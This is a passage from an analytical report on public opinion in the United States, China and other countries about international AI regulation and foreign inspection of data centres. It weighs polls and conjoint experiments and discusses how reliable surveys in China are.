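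People who worried more about China were more likely to favor American arrangements, but not clearly less likely to favor multinational ones. If someone with a concern of 5 were equally likely to choose the US government or a multinational partnership, the model's estimates imply that the same person with a concern of 10 would favor the government by odds of about two and a half to one. The published table does not give the uncertainty around this comparison, so the exact ratio deserves little weight.

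By contrast, people who valued American leadership had higher odds of choosing every arrangement on the list, even a foreign government. Sargent and colleagues conclude that people who care about American leadership tend to have an opinion of some kind, whereas others pick "none of the above". The finding is therefore weak evidence of whether such people would welcome international bodies.

They reach a more hopeful overall conclusion, arguing that many Americans regard "multiparty and international bodies" as trusted providers of effective oversight, even while seeing AI as a contest between nations. The data support a narrower claim. A public-private partnership can be entirely American, so adding it to the multinational option overstates support for international involvement. And because RAND asked about operating AI systems, its results don't show whether Americans would support or oppose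 inspection. A person could want only Americans to operate powerful AI and still welcome foreign inspectors in exchange for inspections of China's programs.

Sargent and colleagues also suggest that wider tensions with China may need to ease before Americans accept governance by institutions outside the United States. This warning fits the regression better than their headline does.

### Would inspectors ease distrust of China?

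Most Americans see China as an opponent. In a poll by NPR, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and Ipsos, 37 percent called it a rival and 21 percent an adversary, while about one in five called it a necessary strategic partner and 2 percent an ally. WBJB's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (2026) reported these results in May. In YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026), a survey of 1,068 adult citizens that month, 16 percent had a favourable opinion of China's leader, Xi Jinping, and 44 percent an unfavourable one.

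Confidence in China's word is lower still. In a 2024 poll on AI development by America's New Majority Project, only 4 percent of voters said they trusted the Chinese Communist Party a great deal to comply. Even among Generation Z, the most trusting group, the figure was 16 percent. These percentages count only the strongest answer, so the other 96 percent did not all expect cheating. Still, an AI agreement that relied on a Chinese promise would start with little support among Americans.

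Inspection is meant for countries that distrust each other, so a voter who expects China to cheat has more reason to want officials inside Chinese data centres than a voter who doesn't. Many Americans reasoned this way about the Soviet Union. In the Maryland survey, too, most voters who found the cheating argument against the weapons treaty convincing must still have supported the treaty.

But some voters may think China would cheat and get away with it, by hiding a data centre or falsifying its records. They might prefer no agreement to one that only the United States would follow. Surprise visits and checks on undeclared sites could win these voters over, since such measures address their objection more directly than scheduled tours do.

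Those same improvements make another fear worse, because an agreement would normally give both sides equal rights, so inspectors with more access to Chinese sites would also have more access to American ones. In the Ipsos poll, seven in ten people wanted the government to bar American companies from selling sensitive high-tech products to China, although 62 percent opposed a significant cut in trade overall. People who oppose selling advanced chips to Chinese companies would probably also object to Chinese officials inspecting a site in Virginia that holds thousands of them. A neutral agency would ease this worry only partly, since it would probably employ some Chinese staff and Americans might doubt that it could keep secrets.

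Voters' beliefs about who is ahead should matter too. If China has the better technology, Americans would learn more from mutual inspection than they gave away. Pew found that 36 percent of adults thought China was more advanced in AI, 12 percent thought the United States was, 18 percent called them about equal and 33 percent were unsure. These beliefs should make Americans fairly receptive to mutual inspection. But Republicans, who support an agreement least, were less likely than Democrats to think China was ahead (30 percent compared with 43 percent). The belief is also easy to change, since an opponent would only need to persuade people that American companies lead, as those companies' own announcements already do.

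None of these pollsters asked whether inspection would make people more willing to sign an agreement with a country they distrust. A pollster could test this by first asking everyone how much they trust China, then describing a different version of an AI agreement to each of three random groups: one with no checks, one with inspectors from a neutral agency in both countries, and one with American and Chinese officials inspecting each other's sites. If inspection makes up for distrust, people who distrust China should support the second version more than the first. Lower support for the third version than the second would show that people object to the inspectors' nationality.

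Until somebody runs that experiment, RAND's regression is the nearest clue, and it suggests that distrust of China may weaken support for inspection without producing outright opposition. The Americans who feared China most did not measurably reject international arrangements, but they preferred to leave AI to their own government and companies. An inspection treaty would have to be more popular than that alternative, which is much more attractive than unrestricted racing, the option pollsters usually offer.

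### What else could have moved the numbers

Poll results on unfamiliar subjects are easy to sway, and four common influences are relevant to this debate. The May Fox poll and the September poll for the Nuclear Threat Initiative show how much each might matter.

Some people say yes to almost any poll question, out of politeness or to finish sooner. If YouGov asked for a plain yes or no on whether working with China serves national security, this agreement bias accounts for some of its 79 percent. But even if a fifth of all respondents would have said yes whatever the question, support among the rest would be about 74 percent, only five points lower. Fox's question avoided this problem because neither of its options was a yes.

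A pollster can make one option so appealing that few people refuse it. The AI Policy Institute's June 2024 poll, published by TIME, asked people to choose between a "careful controlled approach" and moving ahead as fast as possible, which favored the careful option. Wording can also inflate concern about China. In February 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) told 2,076 registered voters that China's latest AI models had caught up with American ones and offered three reactions. Alarm about national security drew 47 percent, alarm about the economy 30 percent, and a lack of concern 23 percent. Adding the first two gives 77 percent alarmed about China, but the question itself encouraged alarm.

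The September poll has the flaw described earlier, because its cooperative option also included responsible management at home. Fox's wording is more balanced but not neutral, because independence appeals to Americans and coordinating regulations sounds bureaucratic. If Fox had offered "act independently, even if AI in other countries goes unchecked", the 49 percent would probably have been smaller. If the other option had been to coordinate "even if foreign officials could inspect American companies", the 51 percent would probably have been smaller, perhaps by a lot.

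Poll sponsors rarely need to distort the answers, since they choose the questions and write the headlines. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Americans Across Party Lines Want the U.S. to Keep Nuclear Limits*, a press release about an earlier poll, links to the September result under a headline saying that 85 percent of voters support "Working with China to Mitigate AI Risks". The headline omits the alternative those voters rejected, which was racing ahead, so a reader would take the 85 percent as approval of cooperation in its own right. The 79 percent is a better measure of that.

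In May, YouGov surveyed 1,000 Americans about China's access to American technology for another sponsor, American Compass, a think tank that has drawn up a plan for controls on chip exports. American Compass' *Disfavored Nation* (2026) leads with the finding that they see China as a rival or adversary. But 余 reports that only 34 percent in the September poll thought the United States should treat China as a rival in AI development. The two results are compatible, because a person can regard China as a rival and still think it unwise to act on that in AI. Each sponsor, however, asked the question whose answer suited it. Fox's near tie is worth taking seriously partly because Fox has no such plan to promote and hires pollsters from both parties. Its interview did include questions about Trump's recent summit with Xi, though, and 52 percent of voters thought Xi had got more of what he wanted.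 Some of them may still have had that in mind when the interviewer reached AI.

People answer poll questions even about issues they seldom think about. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported that, in a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026, 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named it among their top two issues. Fox's interviewers recorded almost no "don't know" answers on coordination, whereas RAND offered "none of the above", and respondents chose it more than any other answer. If a third of Fox's voters had no real view and picked at random, the split would still be about 51 to 49, but only about a third of voters would actually hold each position.

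The issue's low salience limits how much the support found by the Nuclear Threat Initiative would affect votes. In the group's January 2026 poll of 1,000 registered voters on nuclear arms, an older and better-known subject, 91 percent wanted a new agreement with Russia to maintain or cut nuclear limits. Only 54 percent said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who favoured one, and 41 percent said it would make no difference. People also tend to overstate how much a single policy sways their vote. Support for working with China on AI is unlikely to be any firmer.

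Opinions held this lightly could shift with cues from political leaders. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania found little difference between the parties on AI this year, and Matt Levendusky, a political scientist there, says in a release from the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the public "is waiting to see what politicians will do". The parties have already started to diverge on coordination with other countries. Trump has argued against slowing down because China would gain, and the Republicans in the Fox poll lean his way. He could probably also change their minds. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, released a poll of Republican voters this year under the headline *Poll Finds Republicans Want Trump to Negotiate with China on AI* (Rocco). A Republican who chose to "act independently" in May might well back a deal that Trump had struck,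 even one that included inspectors, and some of the Democrats who chose to coordinate might then oppose it.

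## Do people in other countries want AI controlled internationally?

In the May 2026 Fox News poll, American voters split almost evenly over whether the United States should coordinate AI rules with other countries. Most other publics lean slightly towards international rules. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents in five of the seven countries favoured international over national regulation, while Chinese respondents favoured national regulation and Americans had no clear preference. Opinion in China and the United States matters more than in the other five countries because an inspection agreement would need the consent of these two above all.

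### How the experiment worked

Lundgren and Tallberg, political scientists at the universities of Gothenburg and Stockholm, ran a conjoint experiment. They registered their main hypotheses beforehand, which makes it harder to cherry-pick results. The polling company Dynata recruited at least 2,000 adults in each country from online panels, with quotas for age, gender and education.

Respondents read that countries were discussing whether and how to regulate AI, then compared nine pairs of hypothetical proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI", whether government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules, and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally. The introduction described national rules as those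 each country sets for itself and international rules as those many countries agree on. Respondents picked one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).

In the researchers' sample pair, one proposal would protect people's safety through national rules written by government authorities, and the other would promote innovation through international rules written by technology firms. Someone who wants safety, government authority and international rules cannot have all three, and we can't tell from their choice which feature decided it. But respondents judged 256,302 proposals, with the features appearing in every combination, so the researchers could calculate how often people chose proposals with international rules, whatever else those proposals contained. Statisticians call that share a marginal mean. Because every choice is between two proposals,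 a marginal mean of 50 percent indicates that the feature made no difference on average.

Across the seven countries, the estimates imply that people chose international proposals about 51.5 percent of the time and national ones 48.5 percent, and that they chose proposals focused on safety about 56 percent of the time and those focused on innovation 44 percent. In the sample pair, nearly all of the first proposal's advantage comes from safety, because the appeal of international rules almost exactly offsets people's reluctance to let technology firms write them.

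These shares slightly understate how much people cared, because both proposals had the same level in about 43 percent of pairs, so respondents could not express a preference about it. When one proposal was national and the other international, the international one won about 53 percent of the time. Safety beat innovation about 61 percent of the time.

The 53 to 47 preference for international proposals is weak. They scored only 0.06 points higher than national ones on the seven-point scale, and both averaged above the neutral midpoint, so most people who picked a national proposal were probably not rejecting international rules as such. Respondents chose the proposal they saw first 56 percent of the time, regardless of content, so position on the screen mattered about four times as much as whether a proposal was national or international. Random assignment keeps this order effect from biasing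 the result, but the effect suggests that many people had no firm opinion. The preference for international rules was also about three points stronger in the last topic a person considered than in the first, a difference as large as the average effect.

Inattention does not seem to explain the weak preference. About 61 percent of respondents passed a demanding attention check, and their preferences were only slightly stronger.

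### Results by country

The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a proposal's chance of winning, compared with the alternative.

| Country | Respondents | International instead of national | Safety instead of innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 2,026 | +7.0 | +14.2 |
| India | 2,060 | +5.4 | +3.0 |
| Brazil | 2,066 | +4.6 | +9.3 |
| Germany | 2,010 | +4.2 | +21.0 |
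| United Kingdom | 2,029 | +3.4 | +22.2 |
| United States | 2,012 | +0.4 | +16.8 |
| China | 2,036 | −4.0 | +1.3 |

The American result is precise enough to show that any overall preference between national and international rules must be tiny. Its margin of error runs from about one point in favour of national rules to just under two points in favour of international ones. A Fox News poll five months later found much the same, using a different method and a random sample of voters. Two such different polls are unlikely to be wrong in the same way.

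The British, Indian and South African figures are less certain. Few people with little schooling joined the online panels in those countries, so the researchers counted some respondents as heavily as 16 or 17 people to compensate. The British margin of error ranges from about half a point to six points.

Chinese respondents supported regulating AI the most, averaging 5.6 on a seven-point scale. They were over ten percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if government authorities rather than technology firms wrote the rules, but only four points more likely if the rules were national rather than international. The estimates imply that a safety proposal with international rules written by governments would win about 54 percent of its comparisons in China, while one with national rules written by technology firms would win only 47 percent. This suggests that Chinese respondents might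 accept a treaty between governments, although they may not have answered the online survey candidly.

### Warfare, sovereignty and elites

International rules were most popular for warfare, where they added five points to a proposal's chance, and added about two points each for the workplace and policing. Lundgren and Tallberg attribute this to military AI's effects across borders. An army's drones threaten people in other countries, while a call centre's software mostly affects workers in one.

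The questions' wording may also have contributed. The introduction to the warfare questions mentioned "arms races, and compliance with international laws of war", so respondents had just read about international law when they chose. The introductions to the other two topics did not mention other countries.

People also have particular misgivings about some military uses of AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) analyses a January 2026 Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. In every country, people were least willing to accept AI that uses lethal force without human control. But those who saw greater risks in AI tended to support its military use more, perhaps because they thought their country could not safely go without it. Fear of military AI can therefore lead people either to support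 a treaty or to want their own army to have the technology.

The preference for international rules varied with attitudes to sovereignty. Before the experiment, the Swedish researchers asked whether each respondent's country should work with others to solve global problems, "even if this reduces" its national sovereignty. Respondents who agreed had a sizable preference for international rules, while those who disagreed had essentially none, though they didn't turn against such rules either.

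They also had little to object to, because the proposals never specified what a country would give up. A respondent could imagine either foreign officials in a data centre or a shared set of guidelines. If the proposals included inspectors, opposition on sovereignty grounds would probably be stronger and the gap between the two groups wider. Confidence in the United Nations made only a modest difference, and being on the political left or right did not matter much.

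Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 elites, defined as people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 people who had none of the three. Elites cared less about safety, by 8.5 points, and preferred government authority more strongly, by 8.6 points. The two groups differed by 1.5 points on international rules, which chance could easily explain.

The elites in this measure are well-off professionals, few of whom will ever vote on a treaty. Nationality may also distort the measure, because the elite group probably includes many more people from China and India. In those countries, 35 percent and 48 percent of respondents, respectively, had high incomes, compared with about 13 percent of Americans, Britons and Germans. Like elites, Chinese respondents cared little about safety and strongly preferred government authority. The researchers had not planned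 this comparison in advance and describe it as exploratory.

### International rules without inspectors

Even the results from South Africa, the clearest case, do not show support for inspection. Respondents chose between international and national rules, and the questionnaire did not explain how anyone would check compliance. Lundgren and Tallberg give the European Union's AI Act and the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as examples of the most popular combination (safety, government authority and international rules). The OECD's principles are a recommendation to governments, so a person could approve of them without accepting any outside check.

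*Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, by Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, reports an earlier experiment that came closer to the subject because every proposal was an international agreement. The polling company Respondi surveyed 45,135 adults in China, Germany, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States between June and August 2024. People again chose between pairs of proposals. These varied in how many countries would take part (between 40 and 160), who would lead the drafting (the United Nations, the European Union, the United States, China, or India and Brazil together), and which problem they covered, such as autonomous weapons or the use of personal data. Most usefully, they also varied in whether enforcement would be global, multilateral, domestic or absent.

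The public favoured broad participation above all. People in all six countries preferred the United Nations to lead, and they strongly supported some kinds of enforcement. Gallego and colleagues presented these findings as new data in conference slides, and their outline does not make clear how much more popular global enforcement was than domestic enforcement. The difference matters for inspection because under domestic enforcement each government would check its own companies.

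"Global enforcement" is not the same as inspection, since respondents had to decide for themselves whether it meant fines, trade sanctions or visits. A proposal in a conjoint experiment can also win its comparisons without having much support. But respondents also rated each proposal separately, and Gallego and colleagues report "considerable support for global AI governance", somewhat higher among young and highly educated people.

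The oldest of these cross-national surveys, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, asked about checks on AI but not about foreign ones. The Centre, a British government body, commissioned it from the pollster Deltapoll before Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit in 2023. Between 9 and 13 October of that year, Deltapoll interviewed about 10,000 adults online in Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most people in each country agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI to ensure it is safe, from 59 percent in Japan to 76 percent in the United Kingdom and Singapore.

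Support was lower when the tester had government backing. In the United Kingdom, 62 percent supported a government-backed AI safety institute that would evaluate powerful AI, 14 points less than supported testing by independent experts. Support was again lowest in Japan, at 51 percent, and was highest in Italy, at 65 percent. The two questions also differed in other ways, so the gap is not a precise measure of distrust of government. Most respondents probably assumed the backing would come from their own government. If that lowers support, backing from a foreign government could lower it further.

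The published findings of the British survey include nothing about foreign inspectors or a global agency, and neither does Lundgren and Tallberg's questionnaire, which could have covered inspection with one more feature, such as whether international officials could visit AI companies. Researchers therefore know a fair amount about who people in Germany, Britain, India and Japan think should write AI rules and whether they think experts should test AI, but very little about whether they would let foreign officials inspect it.

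### Whom would people trust to regulate AI?

Trust in foreign regulators is another clue to whether people would accept international inspection. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew survey of 25 countries, not including China. From January to April 2025, Pew interviewed 28,333 adults in 24 countries by telephone, in person or through an Australian panel, and it surveyed 3,605 Americans in March. Pew asked respondents how much they trusted the United States, China, the European Union and their own country "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively".

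Across the countries surveyed, a median of 55 percent trusted their own country a lot or somewhat, 53 percent trusted the European Union, 37 percent the United States and 27 percent China. Results varied widely between countries.

| Country | Trust own country | Trust the EU | Trust the US | Trust China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 70% | 71% | 33% | 23% |
| United Kingdom | 57% | 56% | 37% | 24% |
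| Greece | 22% | 38% | 37% | 34% |
| India | 89% | 44% | 64% | 27% |
| Japan | 41% | 43% | 41% | 7% |
| South Korea | 55% | 53% | 58% | 21% |
| Nigeria | 46% | 72% | 79% | 79% |
| South Africa | 64% | 42% | 50% | 57% |
| Brazil | 36% | 26% | 35% | 32% |
| United States | 44% | 43% | 44% | 13% |

The European results are the most encouraging for an international oversight body. In Germany, France, Hungary and the Netherlands, about as many people trusted the European Union on AI as trusted their own country, and Greeks trusted it considerably more. The EU makes AI rules that bind companies in its member states, so these respondents were judging an institution with authority over them. But they have lived with the EU for decades, whereas a new AI agency would start without a record. Trust also varied within Germany, where 43 percent of people with a favourable view of Alternative for Germany,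 a right-wing populist party, trusted the EU on AI, compared with 78 percent of those with an unfavourable view.

Outside Europe the answers are harder to interpret. The question measures whether people think a regulator is competent more than whether they would accept its authority. A Nigerian who trusts China to regulate AI effectively might welcome Chinese officials in Lagos, or might only think that China regulates its own companies well. Many people also had no opinion. In Japan, 37 percent were unsure about the European Union, and nearly a third gave no view of it in India, where 35 percent had heard nothing about AI.

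Trust in a country as an AI regulator closely follows people's general opinion of it. In Turkey, 57 percent of those with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12 percent of those with an unfavourable view. The 2025 figures for the United States are probably out of date, because opinion of the country has since worsened. Pew Research Center's *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (2026) found that favourable views fell by ten points or more within a year in Indonesia, Italy, Nigeria, South Africa, South Korea and Turkey. Four of those six were among the countries that had trusted American AI regulation most. Opinion of China has improved, according to Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (2026), which covers 20 countries, so trust in Chinese regulation may have risen since 2025.

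Pew's survey did not cover Chinese opinion of American regulators. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) reports parallel surveys in the United States and China. Respondents in both countries trusted their own government most and the rival government least, with the European Union, technology firms and research institutes in between. People who thought AI was good for society and supported international cooperation trusted almost all of these institutions more, including the rival government.

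These results favour having a neutral agency carry out inspections over having Washington and Beijing inspect each other. Gallego and colleagues found that people in both countries preferred United Nations leadership, which supports the same choice. But in treaties between two states, the parties have nearly always sent their own inspectors, and a treaty that followed this pattern would require Americans and Chinese citizens to accept inspectors from the government they trust least.

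### Do people in the leading AI countries have more to lose?

Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and the United States are less willing to accept international rules because their countries dominate AI. Research on trade and the environment has found that people's preferences reflect their country's competitive position. A leading country gives up more by accepting common limits, and its citizens may sense this.

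The seven countries offer only a rough test of this explanation. Tortoise Media's Global AI Index, the ranking used in the study, puts five of them in the world's top ten. Three of those five, Germany, India and the United Kingdom, favoured international rules, and India's preference was stronger than Brazil's, although Brazil is outside the top ten. Position in the ranking therefore predicts little. The top ten may be too broad a category, since the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else. But separating out those two leaves only two countries as evidence, and they differ from the other five in many ways besides AI, including their rivalry with each other.

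The American results fit the explanation poorly. If Americans were guarding a lead, they should care a great deal about innovation, yet they favoured safety over innovation by 17 points, a wider margin than in Brazil, India or South Africa. Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that few Americans believe their country is ahead. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* covers a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the consultancy Public First, and in 11 of the countries a clear majority thought China was ahead. Fear of falling further behind also fits the results poorly, because it too should have made Americans favour innovation.

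Attitudes to sovereignty may explain the American result better. Support for cooperation that means giving up some sovereignty was relatively high in Brazil and India, where the public also preferred international rules. American answers were spread more evenly between agreement and disagreement. If more Americans are protective of sovereignty, their average preference for international rules would be weaker even if they never thought about the AI race. Comparing Americans and Germans who gave the same answer on sovereignty would test this, but the published results don't break the groups down by country.

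China fits the explanation better. Chinese respondents were almost indifferent between safety and innovation and preferred national rules overall, strongly so for warfare, where a leading power has the most to give up. Greater trust in their own government than in foreign ones seems a weaker explanation, because such trust does not usually produce a preference for national rules. In Pew's survey, Indians had the most trust in their own country to regulate AI, at 89 percent, yet they still preferred international rules in the Swedish experiment. Only 44 percent of Americans trusted their own country to regulate AI, but they did not prefer international rules.

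The idea that some countries have more to lose may apply better to inspection than to regulation. International rules on workplace software would affect companies everywhere, but inspectors under an agreement on advanced AI would go where the chips are. Brazilians and South Africans could support such an agreement while giving up very little, because few of the inspected sites would be in their countries. Some inspections would take place in Britain, Germany and India, but most would be in the United States and China, where the public is already the least enthusiastic about international rules of any kind.

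## What do people in China think, and can surveys there show it?

In the seven-country experiment, only Chinese respondents favoured national AI rules, by about four percentage points. Neither that experiment nor the better-known surveys about AI in China mentioned inspectors. Nobody seems to have published a poll asking Chinese citizens whether they would let foreign officials into a Chinese data centre, though foreign researchers could have missed one in Chinese. The closest precedent is a 2008 poll about nuclear weapons.

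The AI survey questions closest to inspection are about pausing development and about cooperating with the United States. Another survey covers the terms on which Chinese people expect to deal with Washington. The answers give a rough idea of how people might react to inspection, but respondents have reasons to be careful with pollsters, and the state restricts what pollsters ask.

### Pausing AI and working with the United States

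For *Survey* (2024), Corvino and Li questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, the two most prestigious in China, from 18 to 20 April 2024. They recruited through online forums open only to current students and paid each respondent 3 to 20 yuan. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, published the results.

One of their questions came close to arms control: whether to pause the development of large AI systems "for at least six months worldwide". Of the students, 43 percent opposed the pause and 35 percent supported it. In American polls of adults in 2023, between 51 and 61 percent supported similar pauses. A worldwide pause means little unless somebody checks that every country has stopped, so students who opposed the pause would probably see little point in inspectors to enforce it.

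The Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing research group led by the scientist Zeng Yi, had asked a similar question of another Chinese sample, whose size Corvino and Li don't give. In that survey, 27 percent supported pausing the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, and just under 6 percent wanted to pause all research on large models. If respondents could choose only one answer, about a third wanted some kind of pause, a share similar to the students'. But 91 percent said that an ethics, safety and governance framework should be mandatory for every large model used in social services. Among the students, 85 percent agreed that the Chinese government should regulate AI.

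Most of these respondents wanted rules for AI, and most did not want to pause its development. An agreement to cap the size of new AI systems, with inspectors checking compliance, would therefore meet the same objection as the pause. Common safety standards that let systems keep growing would be less restrictive, and the 91 percent figure suggests that people might accept the standards themselves, though they might still object to foreigners enforcing them.

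Corvino and Li also asked whether students agreed that AI "will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States". About 61 percent disagreed and 26 percent agreed, which they read as a belief that cooperation is necessary. Students who expect AI to be dangerous whatever the two governments do would also have disagreed, but there can't have been many, since only 7 percent of the sample thought that AI's harms could outweigh its benefits. Agreement bias would have reduced the share who disagreed, so 61 percent is, if anything, a little low. The same bias probably inflated the 85 percent for regulation.

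Cooperation can mean a hotline or a joint research programme, and the students were not asked about anything as intrusive as an inspection visit. The students are a poor stand-in for the Chinese public, as Corvino and Li point out, but they may be a better guide to China's future officials, many of whom will come from these two universities.

### Is the optimism real?

The case for admitting inspectors depends on some danger that they would reduce, and Chinese respondents see less danger in AI than most. In a 2022 Ipsos survey, 78 percent thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, the highest share in any country polled. The figure had risen nine points by 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which would put it at about 87 percent. Only 17 percent of Corvino and Li's students thought AI could threaten the human race, and 64 percent disagreed.

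The government welcomes these numbers. The state news agency Xinhua publicised a figure of 69 percent in *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026), without identifying the survey, and attributed it to practical benefits, legal safeguards and a society used to rapid change. The gap between 69 and 87 percent is a reason not to read much into any single figure.

Answers to questions about work are more pessimistic. S&P Global (2026) found that 47 percent of adult internet users in China were afraid that AI could someday eliminate their job, compared with 45 percent in the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* describes a survey of more than 3,000 Chinese internet users by the Tencent Research Institute, which belongs to one of China's largest AI developers. Nearly 80 percent worried that AI would devalue their professional skills.

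In Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*, Zilan Qian argues that the enthusiasm and the worry can have the same cause. China's state sector shed more than 24 million workers by the end of 1999, while the same reforms made other people rich almost overnight. Many Chinese concluded that whoever misses the next big change gets no second chance, which the anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the "last bus" mentality. Someone with this mentality may tell a pollster that AI is beneficial because they think people without it will be left behind. The usual survey questions can't distinguish that belief from simple enthusiasm.

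Whether Chinese people like AI or fear being left behind could matter for an inspection agreement. If they simply liked it, evidence of danger might persuade them to accept limits. If they fear being left behind, limits are frightening in themselves, especially if they doubt that Americans would keep to them. Qian quotes a saying that Mao adapted from Stalin and that still runs through Chinese policy, "those who fall behind get beaten", which opponents of a treaty could use as a slogan.

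That fear is also an argument for inspectors, much as American distrust of China is, provided that they go to both countries.

### Dealing with Washington as an equal

The best recent evidence on which terms people in China find acceptable is about trade. The Carter Center, an American charity that tries to improve relations with China, ran a survey with Emory University and reported it in *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade*. A Chinese survey company questioned 2,506 adults from its panel between 27 October 2025 and 1 January 2026, just as the American and Chinese governments reached a truce in their trade war.

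Fifty-seven percent of respondents expected the trade conflict to end in a balanced agreement with low tariffs on both sides. Another 29 percent expected the United States to make great concessions, 9 percent expected no compromise, and 5 percent expected great concessions from China. In its headline, the Carter Center interprets these predictions as a demand for equal treatment, which is plausible but goes beyond what people answered. Another result shows that demand more clearly, as 62 percent wanted their government to retaliate if Washington started a new trade war, even if that hurt China's own economy.

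The survey also touched on AI indirectly by asking how China should respond to American restrictions on selling it advanced chips. Forty percent preferred limiting exports of rare earths, metals that many electronics manufacturers need. Thirty-five percent preferred investing more in Chinese chips, 21 percent getting around the restrictions through third countries, and 4 percent negotiating with the United States. Respondents seem to have picked a single option, so those who chose something else did not necessarily oppose talks. The results do suggest that most people wanted leverage before negotiating.

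Seventy-three percent of respondents called the United States a threat to China's national security. If an agreement sent American officials into Chinese data centres, these people would have to accept inspectors from a country they see as a threat. They would probably expect at least equal terms in return.

China has some experience of unequal inspections. In 1993 American officials accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. The ship waited at sea for weeks until Saudi and Chinese officials searched it in a Saudi port, with American advisers present, and found no such ingredients. The United States refused to apologise, and Chinese media still recall the episode as a humiliation. A treaty that let Chinese officials search American sites on the same terms would be very different, but opponents could still compare the two.

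### Do people tell pollsters what they think?

Respondents who fear trouble may give the answer they think the authorities want. Researchers look for this with a list experiment, which estimates how many people in a group hold an opinion without any individual having to admit to it.

Suppose a pollster wants to know how many Chinese people would accept foreign inspectors, and randomly assigns respondents to three groups. The first group sees three harmless statements, such as "I exercise every week", and reports only how many apply. The second does the same with a fourth statement added, "Foreign inspectors should be able to visit Chinese data centres". If the first group averages 1.8 and the second 2.2, about 40 percent of people agree with the fourth statement. The pollster can't tell which respondents agree, which protects them. She asks the third group directly whether they agree with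 the statement about inspectors. If only 25 percent say yes, she would conclude that around 15 percent of people hide their support when asked directly.

Protecting respondents in this way makes the estimate much less precise. With 1,000 people in each half, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points, compared with three for a direct question to 1,000 people. The protection also fails for anyone who agrees with all four statements, because an answer of four reveals that they agree with each one.

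In China, list experiments have mostly tested support for the government. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg ran four of them in an online survey and reported in 2019 that direct questions had overstated support by roughly 25 points. In 2024, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick reported finding 50 to 70 percent support for the Communist Party in their experiments, compared with the more than 90 percent that direct questions routinely find. Fear may not explain the whole gap, because careless counting can distort these estimates and some people repeat approved answers out of habit.

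Taking 25 points off the students' 85 percent for regulation would still leave a clear majority. Taking the same amount off the 61 percent who thought cooperation necessary would leave a minority. Corvino and Li single out these two questions as the politically delicate ones, since both results match what the government prefers, and the students had handed over their WeChat IDs in order to be paid. But 25 points is what people hide about their loyalty to the party, and an opinion about AI safety is surely less dangerous. There is a small sign of candour, too. When the students ranked the risks of AI, they put surveillance and loss of privacy first, which is not what a frightened group would volunteer in a country with so many police cameras. (The question did not ask who was doing the watching.)

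Questions about international AI rules are probably not sensitive enough in China to distort survey answers much. The government has called for international AI governance since Xi Jinping announced an initiative on it in 2023, but it also insists on national sovereignty, so a citizen can choose either national or international rules without sounding disloyal. Conjoint experiments also give respondents some cover, because no single choice reveals a person's view of any one feature. Lundgren and Tallberg found that Chinese respondents rated every proposal higher than people elsewhere did, and suspected that people in China tend to use the top of the scale. That tendency would not affect choices between two proposals.

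The makeup of the sample is a bigger problem for the four-point result. Online panels in China lean towards educated city dwellers, and 46 percent of the Chinese sample was highly educated, meaning roughly a bachelor's degree or more. Dynata weighted the answers to correct the balance but gave no one a weight below 0.75, so at least a third of the weighted sample was still highly educated. In the 2020 census, only about a fifth of Chinese adults had any college education, including shorter courses. The Carter Center's researchers matched their sample to the population by age, gender and region, and don't mention education. Farmers and older factory workers, who might feel differently about foreign officials, probably made up little of either sample.

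A direct question about foreign inspectors would be far more sensitive than one about rules. Until the leadership took a position, supporting inspections might look like inviting foreigners into a strategic industry, so a poll would understate support. Once the leadership had signed an agreement, objecting would be riskier, and the same poll would overstate support. In either case, a list experiment could separate private opinion from the approved answer, if the pollster could run one.

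It is uncertain whether surveys can show what people in China think. Since 2004, foreign organisations have had to hire a licensed Chinese firm for their surveys there, and officials must approve questionnaires on social topics in advance. A firm that depends on its licence has reason to drop a question that officials might reject before they see it. Some pollsters leave China out altogether. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* reports that Public First did so in its 15-country poll, but gives no reason.

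The limits may be looser in practice than on paper. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg's Swedish team put its question about giving up some sovereignty to Chinese respondents too, and also asked how much confidence they had in their own government. So researchers could at least try to ask about international inspectors.

### What could Chinese opinion change?

The Standing Committee's vote on a treaty is close to a formality, so public opinion could matter only when the party's leaders decide what to sign or, later, whether to keep honouring it.

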